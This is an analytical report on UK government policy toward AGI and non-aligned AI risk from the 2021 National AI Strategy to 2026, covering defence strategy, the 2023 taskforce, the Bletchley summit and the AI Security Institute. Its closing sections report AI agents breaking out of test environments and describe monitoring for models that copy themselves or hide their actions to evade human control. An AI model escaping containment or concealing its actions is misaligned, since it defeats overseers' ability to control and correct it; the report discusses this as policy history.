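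Germany was the most explicit. In its November 2018 strategy, the federal government distinguished "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intellect, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems, and said its policy was about weak AI. This cleanly solves the problem the British government had with definitions, but it means the German strategy offers nothing to an official who thinks the distinction might break down.

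In China's plan of July 2017, the State Council listed the mathematics and theory of general AI among the subjects for basic research. It also wanted China to be able to assess and control the safety of AI, but it did not describe general AI as a danger in its own right.

The United States is the best comparison, because its officials had considered the question and reached a different view. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI which agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI should have little effect on current policy. Etzioni wrote in his response to Dafoe and Russell that the report had eased some of his concern about the media coverage. Yet the companion plan for federal research, which the Trump administration updated in 2019, had a passage on "long-term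 AI safety and value-alignment". The passage called for research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them and teach them human values.

The American research plan was more practical than anything in the Strategy, since it described what scientists should work on, but it was a plan for researchers. British ministers made their statement in the name of the whole government, in a document they presented to Parliament, and unlike the White House they concluded that the long term deserved attention now. That was unusual among the major powers in 2021, though whether it was unique also depends on the smaller countries' strategies. The wording committed ministers to very little, which may be why a government that wanted the "most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world" was willing to publish it.

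### How people received it in 2021

The people who noticed the statement were mostly already worried about the risks of AGI. On the day of publication, members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good and includes many people concerned about AI risk, shared the two AGI passages online. One was pleased to see AGI safety and catastrophic risks explicitly on the agenda. Another was impressed by the quality of the advice the government had evidently received, though he wondered whether this was normal for British strategy documents.

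The government did little to draw attention to its statement on AGI. The press release for the launch quoted 15 supporters, from Rolls-Royce to the NHS, and none of them mentioned AGI or catastrophic risk. One was Demis Hassabis, whose company, DeepMind, had AGI as its stated aim. He praised the government for recognising the "scale of the opportunity".

Commentators mostly followed the press release and wrote about competition. A typical headline was Global Government Forum's *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower*, and Kaushik (2021), in *UK’s roadmap to AI supremacy*, asked whether an "AI war" was heating up. None of the main commentaries mentions AGI or safety in its headline. The harms Global Government Forum listed were algorithmic bias, discrimination and the misuse of personal and financial data.

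The law firm Clifford Chance began with the Strategy's definition of AI and complained that it was imprecise, which is a practical problem for a company wondering whether a future rule will cover its software. The sentence about AGI placed no duty on anyone, so it would not have affected the firm's advice to clients. Kazim and colleagues read the whole document as mainly a signal. That reading could explain the AGI sentence, since a government can signal that it is thoughtful with very little effort.

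The government announced the Strategy to Parliament in a written statement, so MPs could not question a minister about it in the chamber that day. Nadine Dorries had been in her post for a week. The sentence on non-aligned AGI was on page 60 of the Strategy, where MPs could have missed it.

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of AGI draws attention and money away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased systems turning people down for jobs. This argument was familiar by 2021 but was not prominent in the response to the Strategy. The government had partly answered it in advance by calling present systems its "first focus", and the pillar has pages on fairness, standards and public sector algorithms but only one sentence on non-aligned AGI. Civil society groups concerned about present harms concentrated on the government's reluctance to regulate, which gave them more to criticise.

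## What did government do about AGI risk before 2023?

By the end of 2022 the government had published very little to follow up its statement on AGI. The Office for AI had released no assessment of long-term safety, and ministers were still working out how to arrange horizon scanning after the deadline for it had passed. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) went furthest, promising in June 2022 to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from AI.

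### The Action Plan of July 2022

The 2022 Action Plan, the government's first report on how it was carrying out the Strategy, leaves out the safety commitments. Its governance chapter lists 14 pieces of work, including the transparency standard, the assurance roadmap and the Standards Hub. None concerns AGI, long-term safety, horizon scanning or catastrophic risk. The word "risk" does not appear in the plan, and "safety" appears only three times, in connection with automated vehicles, medical devices and military AI.

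The omission is weak evidence that nobody was doing the work, since officials also left out the update to the public sector guidance on AI ethics and safety, which had nothing to do with AGI. The priorities for the next twelve months are stronger evidence, because an official with a project under way on long-term risk would have wanted it listed there. The governance priorities were the white paper, technical standards and international influence. One stated purpose of the plan was to show that the government was "responding effectively to the latest and most impactful AI developments", and ministers could have reported on more general AI under that heading.

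The plan also gives no budget for safety. Tom Rodden, then chief scientific adviser at DCMS, had said in slides that the plan would follow the 2021 Spending Review and set out "the level of investment in AI". The plan lists many individual sums, such as £1.4 million for research on ethnic inequalities in health and £117 million for doctoral training centres, but none for work on long-term risk. It also gives no total for carrying out the Strategy.

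The government had promised a new edition of the plan every year but did not publish a second. In September 2026 its web page for the plan still listed only the July 2022 version. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is a separate document from the Labour government. There is also no sign that the government published the quantitative indicators. A March 2023 study of the AI sector counted companies, revenue and jobs, which do not show whether officials were preparing for AGI.

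### Assessing long-term risk and scanning the horizon

Two projects came close to parts of the assessment that the Office for AI was supposed to coordinate. On technical expertise in government, the Alan Turing Institute studied regulators' capacity. On the value of research infrastructure, DCMS set up the Future of Compute review to plan the country's computing power, and the Institute studied AI researchers' needs for the review.

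Both subjects matter for safety, since a government that wants to understand the most capable models needs people and computers to test them. But the government commissioned the first study to help regulators apply existing law, and listed the second under Pillar 1 as part of a plan for research and growth. Someone could have used the findings to assess long-term risk, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

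The deadline for horizon scanning was March 2022, or September 2022 if the web version of the Strategy is right. In July 2022 DCMS wrote that its regulatory approach would "require consideration of how to ensure" a horizon scanning function that covered "both immediate and long-term risks". In February 2023 the government was still promising to "look for ways" to do it. Both statements concern the regulatory framework, so they do not rule out a small team elsewhere in the Office for AI that followed the research. But if such a team existed, it is odd that DCMS did not propose to build on it.

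The MOD did monitor developments in AI, for its own purposes. The Defence Safety Authority, which sets and enforces safety rules for the armed forces, was following them to work out how to check military systems in future. The department also promised programmes, with close links to universities and leading companies, to keep up with breakthroughs. It listed these among ways to adopt new AI faster. Staff on these programmes might well notice a dangerous capability, but their job would be to get useful technology into service.

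### Did the "hypothetical" risks line contradict the 2021 statement?

On the day the Action Plan came out, DCMS also published its policy paper on regulation, which asked regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The government had said ten months earlier that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, but that risk was still hypothetical in 2022.

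DCMS addressed the request to regulators, which partly resolves the contradiction. The FCA and the ICO deal with the use of AI in lending or with personal data, and neither could have done much about AGI in 2022. Regulators could reasonably handle present harms while central government monitored long-term risks, and the paper allows for this by mentioning a horizon scanning function. But this division of labour works only if central government does its part, and DCMS was still considering how to arrange that.

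One part of the DCMS paper is harder to explain as advice to regulators, because it says the government itself proposed to focus on issues "where there is clear evidence of real risk or missed opportunities". This is a sensible test for most products, since a regulator can see what goes wrong and then step in. It suits AGI badly if, as Dafoe and Russell argued, the results could be irreversible, because the first clear evidence might then come too late.

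DCMS also said that the risks of AI "depend principally on the context of its application". In the Strategy, the government had warned of risks "inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". Both claims can be true of different systems. But a framework based on uses does little while a company is still training a very capable system that nobody has yet applied, because no sector regulator is responsible at that stage.

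The proposed principles did not fill this gap either. DCMS wanted AI systems to do reliably, in normal use, "what they intend and claim to do". Russell worries about a machine that reliably pursues an incomplete objective. Such a machine might satisfy this principle until what the objective left out began to matter.

The policy paper did not withdraw the 2021 statement, but it set a standard of evidence that a long-term risk could hardly meet. In its call for views, DCMS asked whether the principles covered the "common issues and risks" of AI and what was missing. Someone worried about AGI could have raised it there, but none of the six questions asked about rare or extreme risks.

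### The Ministry of Defence

The Strategy gave the MOD three months to explain how it would adopt and use AI. The department published its explanation in June 2022, almost six months late. The document contains a stray reference to the "Defence AI Strategy 2021", which suggests that officials had drafted at least some of it for publication that year.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out its policy on the responsible use of AI. The ministry wrote the policy's ethical principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, after consulting over 100 experts for more than 18 months. The policy lists problems that officers and developers should expect, two of which resemble concerns about alignment: some systems may behave unpredictably in new environments or as they learn, and some may have unintended side effects. It requires "context-appropriate human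 involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but a person need not approve each shot. For example, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than its crew can react, so the people in charge might exercise control beforehand by setting the limits within which the system operates.

The policy concerns equipment that the armed forces would buy, test and use. The MOD compared AI with electricity, pointing out that engineers do not begin planning a large project by asking whether its electricity will be safe, but deal with safety during design, manufacture and use. The MOD preferred this approach to limits set at the start, which it thought would be arbitrary and soon out of date. Its argument is good when applied to a drone or a logistics system, where testing is likely to reveal faults that engineers can fix. It is less reassuring about a system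 more capable than the people testing it, or a failure that they cannot undo.

In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence undertook to keep "a broad perspective on implications and threats", including "extreme and even existential risks". "Existential" goes further than "catastrophic", the word used in action 10. The commitment appears in the executive summary and again in the chapter on future security policy, where the MOD added that its methods of managing risk must take account of the uncertainty.

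The first half of that sentence is almost certainly not original. In Pillar 3 of the Strategy, a few lines after the statement on non-aligned AGI, the UK Government had written that "we must maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats". Either the MOD's drafters copied the phrase, or somebody helped to write both documents, in which case a defence official may have contributed to the Strategy's wording. The overlap is the best sign that officials outside the Office for AI read the AGI passage and used it.

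The MOD's plans for acting on this were fairly general. It would provide intelligence and analysis to the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of ministers, partly through wargames, scenarios and red-teaming (playing an adversary to find weaknesses). It would work with allies and academics on the strategic effects of AI, and study how AI might interact with cyber, space and nuclear threats. Its firmest commitment was to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons "at all times", whatever AI the armed forces used. This was probably the clearest public progress on the promise to prevent catastrophic risks. The danger it addresses could arise without AGI, because two automated systems reacting to each other at machine speed could escalate a crisis before anyone understood what was happening.

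The other dangers in the chapter are similar, and include deepfakes that paralyse national decision-making, semiconductor shortages and new weapons of mass destruction. Most of them involve an adversary, an accident or a broken supply chain. The MOD wrote that AI, as an enabling technology, "is not itself a threat", whereas the Strategy warned about the technology itself. A diagram on levels of autonomy links "general AI" to systems that make independent decisions "within human-defined goals". The worry about non-alignment is that a general AI might not stay within those goals.

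The MOD's four immediate priorities also left out work on extreme risks. They were to reorganise its data, set up the Defence AI Centre, put the policy on responsible use into practice, and publish plans for technology projects. In *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, a written statement to the Commons, the minister Jeremy Quin presented the strategy as a way to modernise the armed forces and "secure our military edge". The MOD did assign responsibility much more clearly than the Office for AI had. Two senior officials would oversee the work, every part of the department had six months to respond, and a board would review progress each year.

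The department also set up a research centre with the Alan Turing Institute. The centre brought defence officials together with leading researchers, as action 10 had promised, but for a different purpose. *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence*, an announcement by Dstl, the MOD's science laboratory, describes the aim as research on problems "related to advancing" AI capability. GCHQ's entry in the Action Plan likewise concerns its own conduct, as it was developing internal rules for using AI ethically and legally. The security agencies would not normally publish whether they had discussed AGI as the Strategy's "top-level security issue".

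### Takeovers, resilience and research money

The National Security and Investment Act came into force in January 2022. The Action Plan listed it under Pillar 1, among measures on skills and investment. The Act covers assets such as intellectual property as well as companies. Ministers first used it to block a deal that July, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company because they worried that the technology might have military uses. The decision fits the Strategy's promise to act against "potentially concerning actors", but it had no bearing on non-aligned AI. Ministers could not have used the Act to revisit Google's purchase of DeepMind, because it covers only deals completed since November 2020.

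The National AI Strategy said that a forthcoming National Resilience Strategy would review the government's approach to emerging technologies. The Cabinet Office published the resilience strategy on 19 December 2022 as the UK Government Resilience Framework. The framework mainly covers general arrangements for emergencies, such as who is responsible for preparing and how officials share information about risks. These arrangements would help in an AI disaster, but they are not a substitute for a review of the technologies that might cause one.

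During 2021 a House of Lords committee examined how the government assessed and planned for extreme risks. In *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, Whittlestone and Hobson explained that such risks include global catastrophes and threats to humanity's existence, and argued that planners should look at the political, technological and environmental conditions that produce them. The committee's December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, called for a government chief risk officer. It covered national preparedness in general, with AI as one possible source of disaster among many. The government replied in March 2022, nine months before the Resilience Framework appeared.

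The government had also said that the National AI Research and Innovation Programme's emphasis on AI theory would support safety. The Action Plan does not mention the programme by name. The closest item in the plan is an £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation, which the Arts and Humanities Research Council ran with the Ada Lovelace Institute to build public trust in AI "where it is merited". That work was worthwhile, but it was not research on alignment, which is a largely technical problem.

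Some public money may have reached that work without being earmarked for it. The £117 million for doctoral training paid for students in many areas of AI, and some of them may have chosen to study safety. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a publicly funded research network that the MOD named as a partner, studied whether people could rely on autonomous machines, but it started before the Strategy.

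### What ministers told Parliament

The most useful exchange in Parliament came just after this period, on 9 February 2023, when an MP asked what assessment the government had made of the safety of "human-level machine learning systems" and what it was doing to support research on AI safety. The Strategy's commitments had raised similar questions.

Paul Scully, the junior minister, did not identify any assessment in his written answer of 20 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023). He wrote about the forthcoming white paper, the focus on "real risks arising from the use of AI rather than the technology itself", the Standards Hub and the assurance roadmap. He also said the government would look for ways to ensure horizon scanning. On safety research, he cited the £8.5 million ethics programme, which he described as funding "towards safe and ethical AI".

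Scully did not mention the Strategy's statement on AGI, although citing it would have shown that the government had thought about the subject. The officials who drafted his reply may have forgotten the statement, or may not have wanted to invite a question about what had followed. MPs and peers may also have asked earlier questions using other terms, such as superintelligence or general intelligence, so his answer may not be the first on the subject.

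Parliament's interest in AI was growing before ChatGPT. In autumn 2022 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI. The ICO's *UK Parliament consultation* (2022) gives the closing date for evidence as 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. MPs were already asking whether the sector-led approach was good enough, a much broader question than whether anyone was preparing for AGI.

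### Why was so little done?

Missing owners, budgets and deadlines are only part of the explanation. None of the commitments came with money and action 10 had no owner, but the Office for AI was responsible for action 9, and horizon scanning had a deadline. The main problem was that the commitments did not require anyone to publish a document. The assurance roadmap and the MOD's policy were specific documents, and both were published, although the MOD's was late. No one outside government could tell whether a "process" for assessing long-term risk was late, so there was little pressure to start one.

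In a later answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) wrote that the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously", which is very close to the 2021 wording. He could also name the AI Security Institute as the body that gathers evidence on these risks, including the loss of control over autonomous systems. Scully had no such body to name in February 2023.

Political turnover explains less here than it does for the white paper. The ministers who launched the Strategy were still in office when the horizon scanning deadline passed in March 2022, and Dorries and Kwarteng both signed the foreword to the Action Plan. Turnover may have contributed to the lack of a second plan, because by the time it was due in July 2023, a new department had taken over AI and had its own white paper to deliver. Ben Wallace remained defence secretary throughout, and his department did publish its strategy, but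 it did so before the upheaval began, so this is weak evidence that turnover mattered elsewhere.

There is better evidence that AGI received little attention before ChatGPT. The July 2022 policy paper gave GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA as examples of large language models. The problems it listed for such models were privacy and security, offensive content, and bias. Nothing in that list suggests that officials saw the models as a step towards the "more general AI" that the Strategy had promised to watch. ChatGPT did not change this at once, since Scully gave much the same kind of answer almost three months after its release.

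Officials may also have done more than they published. Action 10 involved the national security agencies, which rarely describe their work, and the government keeps its full assessment of national security risks secret. The MOD used a phrase that also appears in Pillar 3, which indicates that the concern had at least reached another department. But even if an assessment was secret, a minister could have said that it existed, and there was no obvious reason to keep horizon scanning of published research secret.

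Most likely, a few officials cared enough to put AGI into the Strategy, but nobody senior then made it a priority or gave staff time to work on it. This was easier to overlook because the department used the word "safety" in a way that let it answer a question about AI safety research by citing a programme on ethics and regulation. If the security agencies did study non-aligned AGI in 2022, the minister did not mention it when an MP asked.

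## What changed in 2023, and did the 2021 statement play a part?

By early November 2023, less than nine months after Scully's answer, the government had recruited specialists, hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded a permanent institute. There is no public evidence that the 2021 statement on AGI caused any of this, though officials probably still shared the concern behind it.

### From the white paper to Downing Street

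The UK government mentioned AGI again in its white paper of 29 March 2023, in a box about assessing risk. It wrote that many AI risks do not fall neatly within one regulator's remit, so it wanted a central function to monitor them across the economy. The function would cover "high impact but low probability" risks, such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and biological dangers. Its staff, including computer scientists, would keep a register of risks and rank them. If no regulator was responsible for a serious risk, they would propose a remedy, such as widening a regulator's remit.

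The Strategy had not ranked the risk of AGI against any other, and officials compiling a register would have to try. If they put the chance of a disaster that kills everyone in the UK at one in a thousand, the expected deaths in a population of about 67 million would be 67,000, roughly the number killed on British roads in 40 years. A very unlikely event can therefore deserve a high place on the list. But the ranking depends on the probability, and there are no past cases of AGI from which to estimate it. The government also wrote that its approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk", which is easier to defend when the damage can be repaired.

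As in 2021, AGI was easy to miss. Donelan's foreword lists physical harm, national security and mental health among the risks of AI, but not AGI. The government had also not yet set up the central function it planned.

On 24 April Sunak and Donelan announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. Ministers compared the group to the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. At first they wanted it to help Britain build and use foundation models as well as make them safe.

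Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. According to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed voluntary safety measures, international cooperation and risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The company heads agreed to work with the taskforce, whose stated aims still included improving public services.

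### Was this the first acknowledgement?

The Guardian reported the next day that No 10 had acknowledged the "existential" risk of AI for the first time. That may be true of the prime minister's own office, but not of the government as a whole. The white paper had used the word two months earlier, and the MOD had used it in June 2022.

The strongest word the Strategy had used for the risk was "catastrophic". But its sentence on AGI was firmer than the joint statement of May 2023 in one respect, because the government said it took the risk seriously. The joint statement records only that existential risk was discussed, and does not mention AGI or explain how AI might threaten human existence.

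In a television interview reported in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford described existential risk as the question of what happens "once we effectively create a new species" more intelligent than people. He separated this from nearer dangers such as new biological weapons, which he thought were already "pretty scary". He introduced the idea as what "the letter writers" had in mind, meaning the researchers and company heads who had signed public warnings that spring, though he could have cited his own government's Strategy.

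### The taskforce, the summit and the institute

In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had written in the Financial Times in April that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". He later reported that when he arrived the department had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Under action 9, the Office for AI was to evaluate technical expertise in government. If anyone had done the evaluation, the department had not acted on it.

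The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and focused on testing these models for dangerous abilities. On 26 October, Sunak said in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. The same day, the government took what he called the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

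One of the papers came from the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser. LBC's *Sunak to address benefits and possible existential threat in speech on AI* (2023) reports that, according to the paper, many experts thought an existential threat very unlikely. However, The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* quotes the paper as finding "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future systems "if misaligned or inadequately controlled". In July 2022 DCMS had wanted to concentrate on issues with clear evidence of real risk, but fifteen months later the government was preparing for a danger because it could not be ruled out.

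Donelan told The Independent that the UK was the "first country in the world to formally summarise the risks" of the technology. The papers were the first public documents to resemble the assessment of long-term risk promised in 2021. Neither she nor Sunak presented them as that assessment, and Sunak's words "for the first time" imply that the government had published nothing similar before.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They attributed this risk to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Strategy had made a similar distinction between bad actors and unsafe technology, but most writers on AI risk make it, so the similarity is only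 weak evidence that the declaration drew on the Strategy.

During the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which took over from the taskforce and would test new models before and after release. Ministers promised to continue the taskforce's funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

### Did the 2021 statement help to cause the turn?

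A citation would be the simplest evidence of the Strategy's influence, but the main announcements don't cite it. In the joint statement of May 2023, the government referred to its white paper and not to the Strategy. Clifford relied on the letters, and Sunak presented his October papers as something new.

There is a little more evidence of continuity inside the civil service. The Office for AI was responsible for both action 9 and the white paper, so the unit that promised in 2021 to assess long-term risk proposed in 2023 to monitor "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". The horizon scanning that officials had failed to arrange by their own deadline also reappeared as one of the white paper's central functions. Somebody there probably remembered the commitment, or at least still shared the concern.

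Stuart Russell, whose work the Strategy cited, gave an account that fits this. In LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023), published eleven days before the Downing Street meeting, he complained that ministers favoured a light touch despite warnings from civil servants that AI could create an existential threat. This is one man's account of unpublished advice, and it does not date the warnings. But if he was right, officials were already worried and had not persuaded their ministers.

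The people who led the new work mostly came from outside. Hogarth and Clifford were investors, and neither had a known part in writing the Strategy. The clearest overlap with 2021 is in the wider circle of experts. Marc Warner, a member of the AI Council, told the BBC in June 2023 that some powerful AGI systems might eventually have to be banned. Jack Clark, who had urged governments in 2021 to monitor AI progress, was by then a leader of one of the three companies that Sunak met, and in July he briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting Britain chaired. Their expertise and companies would have brought them in even without the Strategy's statement on AGI on page 60.

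Some observers saw continuity at the time. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, said that the government had "been alive to the development of AI for some time". Their first example was 2019 guidance on using AI in the public sector, which shows an interest in AI as an administrative tool but has little bearing on AGI.

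The rival account is that ministers acted because of ChatGPT, the public letters and the AI companies. The dates support much of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 the following March. On 22 March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and the taskforce followed a month later. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

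But the dates do not fit every part of the story. Scully's answer in February shows that the release of ChatGPT was not enough by itself. The white paper came out only a week after the open letter, so the letter had little time to shape its text. The best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, came out on 30 May, six days after Sunak's meeting. The heads of the three companies at that meeting all signed it, so Sunak had probably already heard the argument from them in person.

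The companies' part deserves some suspicion, because they had an interest in how the government saw them. A company that warns of a distant danger may gain access to the people who write the rules, and may distract from complaints about its current products. According to the New Statesman, Hassabis later told Keir Starmer's cabinet that AI was a solution for government, not a problem. That briefing and the earlier one on existential threat each suited the prime minister of the day. None of this shows that his 2023 warning was insincere, and Russell and others without a company to protect gave similar warnings.

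Most likely, officials had the idea early and outside events gave ministers a reason to act on it. The 2021 statement may have helped get the phrase about AGI into the white paper. It is hard to see what it contributed to the taskforce, the summit or the institute. Sunak's office drove all three, and people new to government ran them.

### The money

The change in resources is easier to measure, although few of the sums were for safety alone.

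| Date | Sum | Purpose | Was it for long-term AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | None published | Actions 9 and 10, on long-term and catastrophic risks | Yes, but without a budget |
| 2022 | £117 million | Doctoral training in AI | Only where students chose the subject |
| 2022 | £8.5 million | Research on AI ethics and regulation | No |
| March 2023 | £900 million | A very large supercomputer and a shared computing resource for AI research | Not at the time of the announcement |
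| April 2023 | £100 million, initially | Foundation Model Taskforce | Partly at first, and mainly by the autumn |

The taskforce's £100 million was almost twelve times the budget of the ethics programme that Scully had cited in February as evidence of work on AI safety. There was no identifiable spending in 2021 or 2022 on the AGI risk that the Strategy described, so the increase there was larger still. The white paper's foreword gave no funding figure for the central risk function, the only part of the 2023 programme that mentioned AGI.

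The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the institute's American equivalent at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. That implies the British institute gets about $80 million a year, so the commitment outlasted Sunak's government.

### What the government says about AGI now

Since 2025 officials and ministers have spoken more about losing control of AI than about AGI. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In July AISI launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of up to £15 million. Unlike the 2022 programmes, it directly funds work on the problem that the word "non-aligned" describes. That autumn Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of future AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control".

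Ministers discuss AGI when asked. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Leong said for the government that "some experts believe that AGI could be reached by 2030" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He added that nobody could be sure and that the government was preparing for possible rapid progress. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister in 2023, complained that governments, companies and researchers still used the term to mean very different things, a criticism that also applies to the Strategy.

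Later that month the government told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether it is achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. AISI would still watch for "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence". In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Baroness Lloyd said one of the institute's priorities was tracking abilities that would help AI evade human control. Tracking these abilities is much easier than watching for AGI, because a tester can check whether a model copies itself or hides its actions without first deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

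The tone became more urgent after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs on 7 September that ordinary security measures would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He also warned of a significant risk to the public if capabilities outran the means to "secure, control, or reliably direct" them. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported the government's reply that this was not the right approach. A peer also asked about international rules on superintelligent AI. Lord Wood's written answer for the Foreign Office on 28 September discussed "frontier AI" and the existing regulators but did not use the word "superintelligent". Two weeks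 later Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that the country was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

Burnham went further on 30 November, after receiving a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). AISI's experts told him they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement.

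In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the prime minister promised a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The first of his four proposed guardrails was that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This restates the 2021 aim of "human-aligned" AI in plainer words, now with the prime minister's backing. His office also cited another £500 million from the Budget, but did not say how it would be divided between testing frontier models, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

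Neither Burnham's announcement nor Narayan's September statement mentions AGI or the Strategy. Narayan traced AISI to "the commitments made at Bletchley Park in 2023", and none of the 13 speakers in the January debate, Conservative or Labour, referred to the 2021 statement. Party rivalry is a poor explanation for these omissions, since Lord Leong credited the previous government with founding the institute. Narayan's written answer that the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously" is still the closest parallel to the 2021 statement.
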